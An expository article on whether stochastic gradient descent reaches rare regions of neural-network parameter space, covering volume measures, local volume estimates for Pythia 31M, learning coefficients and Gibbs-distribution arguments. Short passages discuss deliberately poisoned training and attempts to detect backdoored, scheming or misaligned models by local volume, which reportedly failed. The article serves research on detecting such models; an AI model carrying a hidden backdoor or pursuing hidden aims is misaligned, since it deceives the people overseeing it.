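# Whether stochastic training of neural networks samples rare regions of parameter space

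## Parameter space, volume and what it means for a region to be rare

An artificial neural network is a function whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers. It starts from random values, measures the network's error on a small random batch of examples, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many thousands of times. The network's parameter space has one dimension for each weight, so each point in it is a complete network and a training run is a path through it. Because the starting point and each batch are random, one question is whether long training amounts to a random search that would eventually find very uncommon configurations, including dangerous ones.

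A region of parameter space could be called rare because it fills little of the space, because a training run spends little of its time there, or because few runs end there. In what follows, a rare region is one that fills very little of the space, whether or not training often reaches it.

### A network with two weights

Two weights are enough for a picture. Mulayoff and Michaeli (2020), in *Unique Properties of Flat Minima in Deep Networks*, analyse a network that multiplies its input by one weight and then by another, $f(x) = w_2 w_1 x$. Its parameter space is a plane. Suppose the training data consist of two examples, both with input 1, whose desired outputs are 0.8 and 1.2. The loss, the number that training tries to reduce, is the average squared error:

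$$L(w_1, w_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(0.8 - w_1 w_2)^2 + (1.2 - w_1 w_2)^2\right] = (1 - w_1 w_2)^2 + 0.04$$

If the loss is the height of a landscape over the plane, the lowest points form the hyperbola $w_1 w_2 = 1$, which has one branch where both weights are positive and one where both are negative.

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves downhill on this landscape by the rule

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta\, g_{B_k}(\theta_k)$$

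Here $\theta_k$ is the list of weights after $k$ steps, $\eta$ is the step size (or learning rate), and $g_{B_k}$ is the gradient (the list of slopes) of the loss on the batch $B_k$. At $(2,\ 0.25)$, the gradient on a batch of both examples is $(-0.25,\ -2)$, so a step with $\eta = 0.1$ leads to $(2.025,\ 0.45)$ and the loss falls from 0.29 to about 0.05. A batch with only the first example leads to $(2.015,\ 0.37)$, and a batch with only the second leads to $(2.035,\ 0.53)$.

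Minibatch noise is the difference between the gradient on a batch and the gradient on all the data, in this case $(0.1,\ 0.8)$ or $(-0.1,\ -0.8)$, and it averages to zero. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that the noise has a covariance inversely proportional to the batch size, is stronger in some directions than in others, and changes from place to place. In the plane, the noise at any point $(w_1, w_2)$ lies along the direction $(w_2, w_1)$, perpendicular to the curve of equal product through that point. On the valley floor, it therefore pushes the network up the valley's sides and never along the floor, rather than shaking it equally in every direction, as is commonly pictured.

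Training starts from parameters drawn from an initialization distribution. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) gives this distribution for a large language model as a normal distribution with mean zero, truncated at three standard deviations. The standard deviation is $0.5/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the width of the model's internal vectors. At the width of DeepSeek-V3, another large model, the same formula gives about 0.006.

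A seed is the number that fixes a training run's random choices. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) comprises ten runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Every run took 143,000 steps with 1,024 text sequences per batch and used the same text collection and settings. Only the initial weights and the contents of the batches differed between seeds. Given those, the update rule determines the rest of the run, so the randomness of training comes entirely from the choice of seed.

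### Why volume needs a measure

Lebesgue measure generalizes area to any number of dimensions. Like area in a plane, it gives equal boxes equal size wherever they lie. It can't measure rarity here because the whole plane has infinite area, so no region is a definite share of it, and the low-loss region has infinite area too. Take the strip around the positive branch of the valley where $w_1 w_2$ lies between 0.9 and 1.1. Its area between $w_1 = 1$ and $w_1 = 10$ is $0.2 \ln 10$, or about 0.46. It has the same area between 10 and 100, and between 100 and 1,000. The strip gets thinner as $w_1$ grows, but too slowly for its total area to be finite.

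Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, proved that this result extends beyond the toy example to networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Multiplying the weights going into that layer by a positive number $\alpha$ and dividing the weights coming out by $\alpha$ leaves the network's output unchanged. Rescaling a small box of low-loss settings around a minimum in this way therefore gives another box of low-loss settings. If the two layers have equally many weights, the new box has the same volume as the original, and for a large enough $\alpha$ the two do not overlap, so repeated rescaling gives infinitely many separate boxes. If the layers differ in size, rescaling can make a single box arbitrarily large. The low-loss region around any minimum with non-zero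 weights in both layers therefore has infinite volume, so volume does not distinguish one such minimum from another.

Infinite regions also occur in practice. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) found that several pixels are never used in a standard set of handwritten digits. A weight attached to such a pixel can take any value without changing the network's behaviour on those images.

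Their remedy is to measure regions with the initialization distribution itself. Write $\mu_0$ for that distribution. The volume of a region $R$ is then

$$V(R) = \mu_0(R) = \Pr(\theta_0 \in R)$$

that is, the chance that a freshly initialized network, before any training, already lies in $R$. This can never exceed 1. If both weights of the toy network come from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, the set where $w_1 w_2$ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, on both branches, has a volume of about 2.7 percent. With a standard deviation of 0.5 it has about 0.3 percent. The set is the same in both cases, so a claim that a region is rare is incomplete until it names the measure. For real networks the shares are incomparably smaller: for one small language model, Scherlis and Belrose arrive at one in a number with 360 million zeros.

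### From parameters to functions

People care about what a network does, and many points in parameter space produce the same behavior. The parameter-function map, named by Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*, takes each setting $\theta$ to the function $f_\theta$ that the network computes with it. In the toy network, the function depends only on the product of the weights, so $(1, 1)$, $(2, 0.5)$ and $(-4, -0.25)$ all map to the same function.

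Larger networks have the same redundancy in more forms. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) defines a parameter space symmetry as a transformation $\phi$ of the weights for which $f_\theta(x) = f_{\phi(\theta)}(x)$ for every input $x$ and every setting $\theta$ of the weights. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) catalogue the known kinds in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. Swapping two hidden units in a layer, along with their connections, leaves the network's function unchanged, so a single layer of 40 units has 40 factorial, or about $8 \times 10^{47}$, equivalent orderings. Flipping the signs of both the incoming and outgoing weights of a tanh unit also leaves the function unchanged. In the attention layers of a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, the same is true of multiplying one set of weights by any invertible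 matrix and the matching set by its inverse.

Some functions take up far more of parameter space than others. Symmetry alone would not cause this, since every function might have the same number of copies. Valle Pérez and colleagues took a network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one yes-or-no output. There are $2^{128}$ possible functions of that type, and they checked that the network can express almost all of them. They then drew up to ten billion random weight settings and counted how often each function came up. The frequencies covered as many orders of magnitude as a sample of that size can show. A fitted curve put the full range at about 39 orders of magnitude, but that figure extrapolates far beyond the sample. There is stronger evidence for the direction of the skew, since the functions that came up often were all simple, meaning that their tables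 of outputs compress well. Changing the distribution of the weights barely changed the curve. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) treats this skew towards simple functions as a recurring finding across common architectures.

A kind of behaviour may be rare in parameter space because few functions show it, or because each function that shows it occupies little volume.

### Volume, time spent and where runs end

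None of this yet involves training. Two further quantities do, and neither equals the volume by definition.

One is the share of a run's steps that fall in the region. Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2024), in *What Is the Long-Run Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent?*, define the mean occupation measure of a region $R$ after $n$ steps as

$$\mu_n(R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \mathbf{1}\{\theta_k \in R\}\right]$$

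The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\theta_k \in R\}$ equals 1 if the network is in $R$ at step $k$ and 0 otherwise. The sum divided by $n$ is therefore the fraction of steps a run spends in $R$, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages that fraction over the randomness of training.

The other is the share of independent runs of $N$ steps that end in the region, $\Pr(\theta_N \in R)$, which one estimates by training with many seeds and counting. Scherlis and Belrose point out that the chance that SGD produces a given behaviour is almost exactly the initialization measure of the starting points that lead to it. Those starting points make up the region's basin, so the share is closely tied to the basin's volume rather than to that of $R$, and the basin can be huge even when $R$ is tiny.

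The share of time one run spends in a region can be very different from the share of runs that end there. If every run of 143,000 steps enters a region 1,000 steps before the end and stays, all the runs end there, but each has spent only 0.7 percent of its time there. Azizian and colleagues use as an illustration a two-parameter landscape with four separate lowest points. Without noise, each run in this landscape would settle near one of these points and spend almost all its time there, while the end points of many runs would be spread over all four. One run shows where many would end only if the process is ergodic, meaning that its long-run share of time in each region is the same from any start, and the run is long enough to approach those long-run shares.

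Even for a simple loss, a region's volume can differ greatly from either of these quantities. Let the loss be $L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}w^2$, which has its minimum at zero, and let $R$ be the weights within one millionth of zero. If the initial weight is drawn uniformly from between $-1$ and $1$, $R$ takes up one millionth of the volume of that interval. Gradient descent with step size 0.1 multiplies the weight by 0.9 at each step, so every run is inside $R$ after 132 steps and stays there. A run of 1,320 steps therefore spends at least 90 percent of its time in $R$.

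With 100 weights, each in its own bowl of this shape, the volume drops to $10^{-600}$ and the number of steps is still 132. Someone drawing weights at random would in practice never hit the region. In the one-weight case, the weights above 0.5 fill a quarter of the starting range, yet no run of more than a few steps ends there. If noise persisted at the bottom, the weight would jitter around zero and be inside $R$ only some of the time, but runs from every start would still gather near the bottom.

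Even among settings with the same loss and the same function, the chance that training ends in a region need not be proportional to the region's volume. In the two-weight valley, the sides grow steeper far from the middle, and gradient descent with step size $\eta$ cannot settle where the curvature exceeds $2/\eta$. With a step size of 0.1, it can settle only on the part of the floor where $|w_1|$ is between about 0.32 and 3.15. When Mulayoff and Michaeli started gradient descent near a steep part of the floor, it slid along the valley until it reached a flat enough place.

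This affects how much one can infer from a volume. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that a function on long strings of bits occupies exactly zero volume in a transformer's parameter space if every string has at least one bit whose flip changes the output. (Parity, whether the number of ones is odd, is such a function.) It concludes that transformers are very unlikely to generalize towards functions like these. That conclusion relies on a Bayesian picture of training, in which learning only reweights the initial distribution and so can never give weight to a set that had none. Gradient descent can, in the long run, converge to a set of zero volume. The valley floor of the two-weight network has zero area, yet almost every run started near it approaches it. To connect volume to training, Valle Pérez and colleagues explicitly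 make the informal assumption that SGD samples the zero-error region close to uniformly. The volume hypothesis is the broader empirical claim, which could be false, that training favours the kinds of low-loss networks that fill more volume.

### Harmful regions

A harmful region is the set of parameter settings whose networks do well on the training data but behave dangerously on some other inputs. Such a region can exist because, for example, two networks that differ only in the weights on the unused pixels have the same loss on the digits but may give entirely different answers on an image where those pixels light up. Mulayoff and Michaeli note a more general version for linear networks: when the training inputs do not span the input space, some directions in parameter space change the function without changing the loss. A low training loss therefore does not show that a network is outside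 the harmful region.

The risk from a harmful region depends on how training moves through parameter space. If training sampled low-loss networks in proportion to volume, the chance of a harmful result would be the harmful region's share of the low-loss volume. Measuring volumes would then help assess safety, and Scherlis and Belrose hope that estimates like theirs may eventually help to detect backdoors (bad behaviour that appears only after a trigger) or scheming (the pursuit of hidden aims). If training eventually went everywhere, it would reach even a tiny harmful region given enough time, so the risk would depend on the length of the run. But if training behaves more like the bowl, both the volume share and the run length can mislead, because the result depends on whether the slopes on the way down lead into the harmful region or past it.

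The risk also depends on which version of the network people use. If a developer deploys only the final weights, what matters is the share of runs that end in the harmful region. A run that passes through the region earlier, say at step 40,000, does damage only if someone deploys that intermediate version or if the network can already act on the outside world during training.

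## How much of parameter space a trained network occupies

To judge whether a region's small volume prevents training from reaching it, we need to know the size of the regions that training does reach. The obvious ones to measure are those around trained networks that work. Scherlis and Belrose obtained their figure for a small language model, 1 in 10^360,000,000, by starting at the trained network and measuring how far the region extends in random directions.

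### Measuring outward from a trained network

The trained network serves as an anchor. Around it lies a neighbourhood of networks that behave almost identically, and the volume of that neighbourhood is the anchor's local volume. To say what "almost identically" means, Scherlis and Belrose use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. If the anchor gives each possible next word $y$ the probability $p(y)$, and an altered network gives it $q(y)$, the divergence is

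$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y) \ln \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The divergence, measured in nats, is zero when the two networks agree and positive otherwise. If the anchor gives two words a probability of 50 percent each and the altered network gives them 57 and 43 percent, the divergence is about 0.01 nats, which is the usual cutoff for the average over held-out inputs. For the language model, these inputs were 20 text sequences totaling 10,926 tokens (words or pieces of words).

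The measurement itself is simple. Pick a direction in parameter space at random, and move the weights along a straight line in that direction until the average divergence from the anchor reaches 0.01 nats. Record the distance $r$. Repeat this for $k$ directions, raise each distance to the power $n$, where $n$ is the number of weights, and average:

$$\hat V = \omega_n \cdot \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} r(u_i)^n$$

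Here $u_i$ is the $i$-th direction and $\omega_n$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions. The radius is raised to the power $n$ for the same reason that the area of a slice of a disc is proportional to the square of its radius. This formula gives ordinary volume. Replacing $r^n$ with an integral of the initialization distribution's density along the line gives volume under that distribution.

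*Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (Huang, Emam and colleagues, 2019) introduced the original version, which defines the neighbourhood by a training loss below 0.1. The KL version compares each network's outputs with the anchor's instead of with the correct answers, so it also works when the anchor is not at a minimum of the loss.

### Why the plain average falls short

Raising distances to the power of 30 million makes small differences enormous. If the distance in one direction is 1 percent longer than in another, its term in the average is larger by about 132,000 orders of magnitude. The largest term therefore accounts for almost all of the average, and the result depends on whether the sample includes the longest directions.

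It almost never does. Suppose a network has 1,000 weights and its neighbourhood is an ellipsoid that extends a distance of 1 along half the axes and 10 along the other half. Its volume is $10^{500}$ times that of a ball of radius 1. A random direction is a mixture of all the axes, and the short ones limit how far it can go:

$$\frac{1}{r^2} \approx \frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{1}{1^2} + \frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{1}{10^2} = 0.505$$

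This gives $r \approx 1.41$ and $r^{1000} \approx 10^{148}$, which is 352 orders of magnitude too small. The missing volume lies in directions almost entirely along the long axes, which random sampling would practically never find. Drawing more directions hardly helps, because nearly all of them give estimates that are too small by a similar amount. For an ellipsoid of the same proportions in 30 million dimensions, the estimate would be too small by more than ten million orders of magnitude.

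The formula is correct on average, but almost every estimate is too low. By Markov's inequality, the chance of overestimating the volume by $m$ orders of magnitude is at most one in $10^m$.

Scherlis and Belrose reduce the shortfall by preconditioning, which means sampling the long directions more often and then correcting for this. They multiply each random direction $u$ by a matrix $P$ with determinant 1 to get $v = Pu$, measure the distance $r$ along $v$, and divide $r^n$ by $|v|^n$. In the example, the ideal $P$ stretches the long axes by $\sqrt{10}$ and shrinks the short ones by the same factor, so every direction gives exactly $10^{500}$.

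For a real network, one has to guess in which directions the region extends furthest. Adam, a common variant of SGD, keeps a running average of the squared gradient for each weight, and a weight whose gradients have been small can probably change a lot without much effect. In a test network with 4,810 weights, a preconditioner built from these averages gave much larger, and therefore better, estimates than plain sampling. A preconditioner built from the full matrix of curvatures, which should describe the region's shape best, barely improved on plain sampling. This surprised the researchers, who could not fully explain it.

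### The figure for Pythia 31M

The language model was Pythia 31M, from the research group EleutherAI. The estimated chance of drawing a network within 0.01 nats of it from the initialization distribution is

$$\Pr \approx 10^{-3.6 \times 10^8}$$

A machine that drew $10^{18}$ complete networks every second for the age of the universe, about $4 \times 10^{17}$ seconds, would make about $4 \times 10^{35}$ draws. If each draw had a one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$ chance of success, the chance of the machine succeeding even once would be about one in $10^{359{,}999{,}964}$.

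This counts only the neighbourhood of one particular set of weights. One might suspect that the figure is so extreme because it ignores the equivalent copies that come from reordering hidden units. According to EleutherAI's *Pythia-31M* model card, the network has 30,494,720 weights in total, with six layers and eight attention heads per layer. A published copy of its configuration, *pythia-31m (fp32)*, gives 1,024 hidden units for each layer's feed-forward block. The number of ways to order 1,024 units is

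$$1024! \approx 10^{2640}$$

The units in six layers can be ordered in about $10^{15{,}838}$ ways, and reordering the attention heads adds 28 to that exponent. The initialization distribution is the same for all the units in a layer, so every reordered copy has the same volume. Including all the copies changes the exponent of the volume from 360,000,000 to about 359,984,000, a difference of less than 0.005 percent.

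The cutoff matters more, though still not much. Scherlis and Belrose found that the volume grows roughly as the cutoff to the power $n/2$, as in a simple bowl. Relaxing the cutoff from 0.01 to 0.1 nats therefore adds about 15 million to the logarithm of the volume, or 4 percent of the total.

Other networks may predict text just as well while differing from this one by more than 0.01 nats. Each has its own neighbourhood, so the combined volume of all good language models of this size could be far larger than the volume of one neighbourhood.

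The volume also changed during Pythia's training, dropping quickly at first and then declining smoothly. As the model learned, fewer and fewer nearby parameter settings shared its behaviour.

### How accurate the estimates are

Scherlis and Belrose say it is still unclear how close their estimates are to the true volumes. Even with preconditioning, the method probably underestimates them. It also counts only settings connected to the anchor by a straight line that stays within the neighbourhood. In the two-weight valley, the floor is curved, so these lines soon run into the sides and miss most of it.

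If each weight were set using 32 random bits, the chance of reproducing the trained Pythia network exactly would be about one in $10^{2.9 \times 10^8}$. That is higher than the estimated chance that a random initialization would land anywhere in the network's neighbourhood. One possible reason is that training moves many weights far outside the usual range of initial values, where the initialization distribution puts almost no probability. Underestimation of the neighbourhood's probability could account for the rest of the difference.

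Errors of this kind matter most when comparing two networks. Fan, Sandlund and Ko point out in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) that one lucky draw along a flat direction can make a small region look larger than a big one. They still consider the method useful when the differences between regions are much greater than the errors, as they found in most of their image experiments.

An estimate that is almost certainly too low cannot prove that a region is small. But for the imaginary machine to have had a fair chance of success, the Pythia estimate would have to be too low by all but about 36 of its 360 million orders of magnitude. *Density of states in neural networks* (Mele, Menichetti and colleagues, 2024) avoids the straight-line problem for much smaller networks, whose weights can only be plus or minus one, by estimating how many of the possible weight settings produce each number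 of errors.

### The local learning coefficient

Local volume gives the size of a region at one chosen cutoff. The local learning coefficient, which Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, introduced, describes how quickly the region shrinks as the cutoff gets stricter. Let $V(c)$ be the volume of the settings near a minimum whose loss is within $c$ of the lowest value there. For small $c$, and leaving aside a possible logarithmic factor,

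$$V(c) \sim c^{\lambda}$$

and the exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. Halving the tolerance divides the volume by $2^\lambda$.

For the two-weight loss $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, which is a round bowl, the region is a disc of area $\pi c$, so $\lambda = 1$. The valley of the two-weight network has $\lambda = 1/2$, because its floor is flat in one direction and its width in the other grows as $\sqrt{c}$. For $w_1^2 w_2^4$, which is flatter still near its minimum, Lau and colleagues give $\lambda = 1/4$. A bowl with $n$ weights and no flat directions has $\lambda = n/2$, and flat directions lower it. A region with a lower $\lambda$ keeps more of its volume as the tolerance tightens.

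To estimate $\lambda$, one lets a noisy version of gradient descent wander around the trained weights $w^*$, with a pull that keeps it nearby, and measures how far the loss rises on average:

$$\hat\lambda = N\beta\left(\mathbb{E}[L(w)] - L(w^*)\right), \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{\ln N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of training examples, $L$ is the average loss on them and $\beta$ sets the strength of the noise. In a bowl, each weight raises the average loss by $1/(2N\beta)$, so the estimator correctly gives $n/2$ for $n$ weights. Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on linear networks with up to 100 million weights, where the exact value is known from theory, and found it accurate. The estimate depends on how well the noisy process explores the neighbourhood, so *From Global to Local* (2025) tests sampling methods by checking whether they recover the right $\lambda$.

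The coefficient determines which region is larger as the tolerance $c$ approaches zero, which a volume measured at one tolerance cannot show. At any realistic tolerance, however, the constant factors can matter more. Suppose one region has volume $10^{-6} c^{1/2}$ and another has volume $c$. The first is larger at tolerances below $10^{-12}$ because its exponent is lower, but at a tolerance of 0.01 it is 100,000 times smaller. Scherlis and Belrose therefore measure the volume itself across a range of cutoffs.

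The two approaches give different exponents. The local volumes shrink with an exponent close to $n/2$, as if there were no flat directions, but learning coefficients measured on the training loss are lower. Scherlis and Belrose suspect that the KL divergence has fewer flat directions than the loss, or that the initialization distribution limits how far the flat directions extend.

Lau and colleagues also trained an image network, ResNet-18, with different settings. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum (carrying over part of the previous step) all led to lower coefficients and better accuracy on new images, even though most runs brought the training loss close to zero. So the kind of low-loss region a run reaches depends on the training settings as well as the geometry of the loss.

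### Networks trained to generalize badly

If volume helps to explain why trained networks usually generalize well, networks that fit the training data but fail on new data should occupy less of it. Ordinary training seldom produces such networks, so Huang and colleagues made them on purpose. They "poisoned" the training by adding a second set of examples and rewarding the network for getting those wrong:

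$$L(\theta) = (1-\beta)\, L_{\text{train}}(\theta) + \beta\, L_{\text{wrong}}(\theta)$$

In this formula, $\beta$ sets the weight of the poison, and $L_{\text{wrong}}$ is low when the network confidently rejects the correct labels. On photographs of house numbers, an ordinary network and a poisoned one both classified every training image correctly. The ordinary network classified 97.1 percent of new images correctly, and the poisoned one 28.2 percent. The regions around good networks were at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger than those around bad ones.

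A small difference in width is enough to produce that gap. In a network of about 270,000 weights, a region that extends 9 percent further in every direction has a volume 10,000 orders of magnitude larger. In a simpler task, separating two interleaved spirals of points, Huang and colleagues started poisoned training from various stages of an ordinary run and found a bad minimum close to each one. The ordinary run passed all of these minima and ended at a network that classified 98.5 percent of new points correctly.

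Scherlis and Belrose repeated the comparison with ConvNeXt Atto, an image network with 3.4 million weights. At the end of training, the poisoned network had a smaller local volume than the ordinary one, even when they measured it only on clean images. But for much of the run, including at step 20,000, the poisoned network had the larger volume. Its volume fell below the ordinary network's only around step 30,000, at about the time when the losses on the poison examples and the validation images diverged sharply. Their explanation is that the poison at first only slowed learning, so the network stayed closer to its random initialization, and that the network later began to learn the wrong answers, which took up more of its capacity.

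Low volume is not a reliable sign of a bad network, either. Fan and colleagues compared image networks trained on 60 handwritten digits with networks trained on 60,000, using loss on the 60 to measure the volume of both. The networks trained on more data classified about 98 percent of new digits correctly, against 68 percent for the others, but occupied far less volume. Across dataset sizes, the radius of the region that training found shrank by roughly a third for every tenfold increase in data. In a network with a million weights, this shrinks the volume by about 180,000 orders of magnitude.

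Attempts to use local volume to detect misaligned models and anomalous inputs have so far failed. In a follow-up, EleutherAI tested the measure on models that other researchers had deliberately trained to be aligned or misaligned. If the misaligned models had smaller volumes, their behaviour should have been more sensitive to random changes in their weights. It was slightly less sensitive on average, and the measure separated the two groups poorly. Adding noise to the models' activations instead of their weights worked much better. EleutherAI also tried to identify anomalous inputs by their small local volumes, which did worse than guessing. The group then said it had no plans to continue the work.

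### Small regions that training reaches

The Pythia figure describes a model that an ordinary training run produced, so a volume of one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$ for a harmful region would not alone be a reason to expect training to miss it.

The same holds after the training loss has stopped improving. Fan and colleagues trained small networks on arithmetic modulo 97 and extended the runs from 500 passes through the data to 5,000. The training loss hardly changed, but accuracy on new problems rose sharply, an effect known as grokking. Meanwhile the volume fell steadily, so networks that already fitted the data moved into a smaller region that held a better solution.

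Scherlis and Belrose separate the role of volume from that of training. For two regions $A$ and $B$ with low training loss,

$$\log \frac{\Pr(\theta_N \in A)}{\Pr(\theta_N \in B)} = \log \frac{\mu_0(A)}{\mu_0(B)} + \log \frac{\bar f_N(A)}{\bar f_N(B)}$$

The first term on the right compares the volumes of the regions under the initialization distribution $\mu_0$. In the second, $\bar f_N(A)$ is the average factor by which $N$ steps of training raise or lower the probability density inside $A$. In the bowl with 100 weights, the region near the bottom has a volume of $10^{-600}$ and every run ends in it, so the factor for that region is $10^{600}$.

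One version of the volume hypothesis is that the volume term outweighs the density term, so volume predicts the outcome. The density ratio can be as large as a volume ratio of 10,000 orders of magnitude, because densities also multiply across dimensions. With 270,000 weights, if training concentrates runs 9 percent more tightly in every direction around $A$ than around $B$, the density ratio is about 10,000 orders of magnitude.

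## When noisy training visits regions in proportion to volume

If training raised the probability density by the same factor in every low-loss region, the number of runs ending in each region would depend only on its volume. Langevin dynamics, a noisy version of gradient descent, comes close to this in the long run. Its noise has the same strength in every direction and at every point of parameter space. Minibatch noise varies with both direction and position, so the Langevin result may not fully apply to SGD.

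### The ideal case

In Langevin dynamics, each step follows the gradient on all the data and adds random noise:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta \nabla L(\theta_k) + \sqrt{2\eta T}\;\xi_k$$

Here $\xi_k$ is a list of independent normal random numbers with variance 1, one for each weight, and $T$ is the temperature, which sets the strength of the noise.

To find where this process spends its time, imagine a huge number of networks following the rule at once, and let $p(\theta)$ be their density at $\theta$. The slope carries networks downhill, which gives a flow of $-p\nabla L$. The noise carries them from crowded places to emptier ones, which gives a flow of $-T\nabla p$. The density stops changing once the two flows cancel:

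$$p\nabla L + T\nabla p = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \nabla \ln p = -\frac{\nabla L}{T} \quad\Rightarrow\quad p(\theta) = \frac{1}{Z}\,e^{-L(\theta)/T}$$

This is the Gibbs distribution, and $Z$ is the constant that makes the total probability 1. Points with equal loss have equal density. If one point's loss is higher than another's by $T$, its density is about 37 percent of the other's.

Equal density at equal loss means that time is proportional to ordinary volume, which can be infinite. In the two-weight valley, the total of $e^{-L/T}$ is infinite, so there is no stationary distribution and the process wanders along the floor forever. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, solves this problem. It adds a penalty of $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}|\theta|^2$ to the loss, and the density becomes

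$$p(\theta) \propto e^{-L(\theta)/T} \cdot e^{-\gamma|\theta|^2/2T}$$

The second factor is a normal distribution with variance $T/\gamma$ for each weight. If the initial weights come from that same distribution, it is the measure $\mu_0$, and training divides its time between two regions with the same loss in exact proportion to their volumes. This requires Langevin noise, matching weight decay, small steps and a run long enough that the starting weights no longer affect where it spends time.

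*From Global to Local* notes that, even with ideal noise, taking discrete steps can keep the process from converging to the Gibbs distribution when minima are degenerate, meaning that the loss has zero curvature there in at least one direction. It also shows that the usual conditions for convergence do not hold for linear networks with more than one layer.

### Loss against volume

The time spent in a whole basin depends on its depth and its width. Suppose that the loss near a minimum is a bowl with lowest value $L_{\min}$ and curvatures $h_1, \dots, h_n$ along its axes. The Laplace approximation treats the bowl as if it went on forever, which makes the basin's total weight easy to calculate:

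$$W \approx e^{-L_{\min}/T} \prod_{i=1}^{n} \sqrt{\frac{2\pi T}{h_i}}, \qquad -T\ln W \approx L_{\min} + \frac{T}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln h_i + \text{constant}$$

The quantity on the right is the basin's free energy, and the process spends the most time in the basin with the lowest free energy. The first term depends on the loss, and the second depends on the volume because the bowl's width along axis $i$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt{h_i}$.

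If two basins in 1,000 dimensions have the same lowest loss but one is 1 percent wider in every direction, noisy training spends $1.01^{1000}$, or about 21,000, times as long in the wider one. For training to spend equal time in both, the narrower basin would have to be deeper by $T \ln 21{,}000$, or about $10T$, where $T$ is the temperature. At a temperature of 0.001, that is a loss difference of about 0.01.

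$10T$ is small compared with the loss that the noise itself adds. In a bowl, the noise keeps the average loss $T/2$ per weight above the minimum, or $500T$ for 1,000 weights. The $10T$ from an extra 1 percent of width is therefore 2 percent of that excess loss. The percentage is the same for a network with 30 million weights, although the gap in volume is vastly larger.

In *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Smith and Le (2017) used this trade-off to explain why SGD finds networks that generalize. In Bayesian statistics, the posterior distribution over the weights is the prior distribution multiplied by the probability that each network assigns to the data, rescaled so that the total is 1. If the loss is the average negative log-probability of $N$ examples, the posterior is a Gibbs distribution with temperature $1/N$, multiplied by the prior.

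The total weight of a basin under this scheme is called the evidence for it:

$$\ln(\text{evidence}) \approx -C_{\min} - \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln\frac{c_i}{\alpha}$$

Here $C_{\min}$ is the lowest value of the total loss over all examples, including the penalty from the prior, $c_i$ are the curvatures of that loss, and $1/\alpha$ is the variance of the prior. The second term gives the Occam factor, roughly the fraction of the prior's volume consistent with the data. A weight whose curvature is 100 times $\alpha$ contributes a factor of one tenth. Smith and Le note that this avoids the objection of Dinh and colleagues. Rescaling the weights changes both the curvatures and the prior, and the two effects cancel.

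One test of the idea used a network with 800 hidden units, trained on 1,000 handwritten digits. With the step size fixed, accuracy on new digits was highest at an intermediate batch size. The best batch size grew in proportion to the step size over two orders of magnitude. In larger experiments, it also grew in proportion to the size of the training set. These results fit a trade-off in which less noise leads to deeper minima and more noise leads to wider ones.

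In *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in language models. They trained models of 170 million weights with batches of either 0.49 million or 7.8 million tokens and plotted the loss along a random direction from the current weights. Late in training, the valley around the small-batch model was wider.

Both experiments show that noise affects the width of the minima that training finds. But they don't show that the time spent in a basin follows the Gibbs formula, because other kinds of noise could also push training out of narrow basins.

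### The temperature of minibatch noise

Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, worked out when SGD does follow the formula. They make four assumptions about SGD near a minimum:

- The minibatch noise is Gaussian.
- Its covariance is the same throughout the region that SGD visits.
- The steps are small enough to treat as continuous motion.
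- The loss is a bowl that curves upward in every direction.

Under these assumptions, the weights settle into a normal distribution around the minimum. Its covariance $\Sigma$ satisfies

$$H\Sigma + \Sigma H = \frac{\eta}{B}\,C$$

where $H$ is the matrix of curvatures, $B$ is the batch size and $C$ is the covariance of the gradient on a single example. If the gradient has the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, the solution is $\Sigma = \frac{\eta\sigma^2}{2B}H^{-1}$. That is the Gibbs distribution with temperature

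$$T = \frac{\eta\,\sigma^2}{2B}$$

With a step size of 0.1, a variance of 1 and batches of 100 examples, the temperature is 0.0005. Doubling the batch size or halving the step size halves the temperature.

Mandt and colleagues wanted to use SGD to draw samples from a posterior with little computation. They adjust the step size and the relative size of steps in different directions until SGD's distribution matches the posterior as closely as possible. This adjustment is needed because the distribution of ordinary SGD does not already have the right shape. Adding momentum changes the size of the distribution but not its shape.

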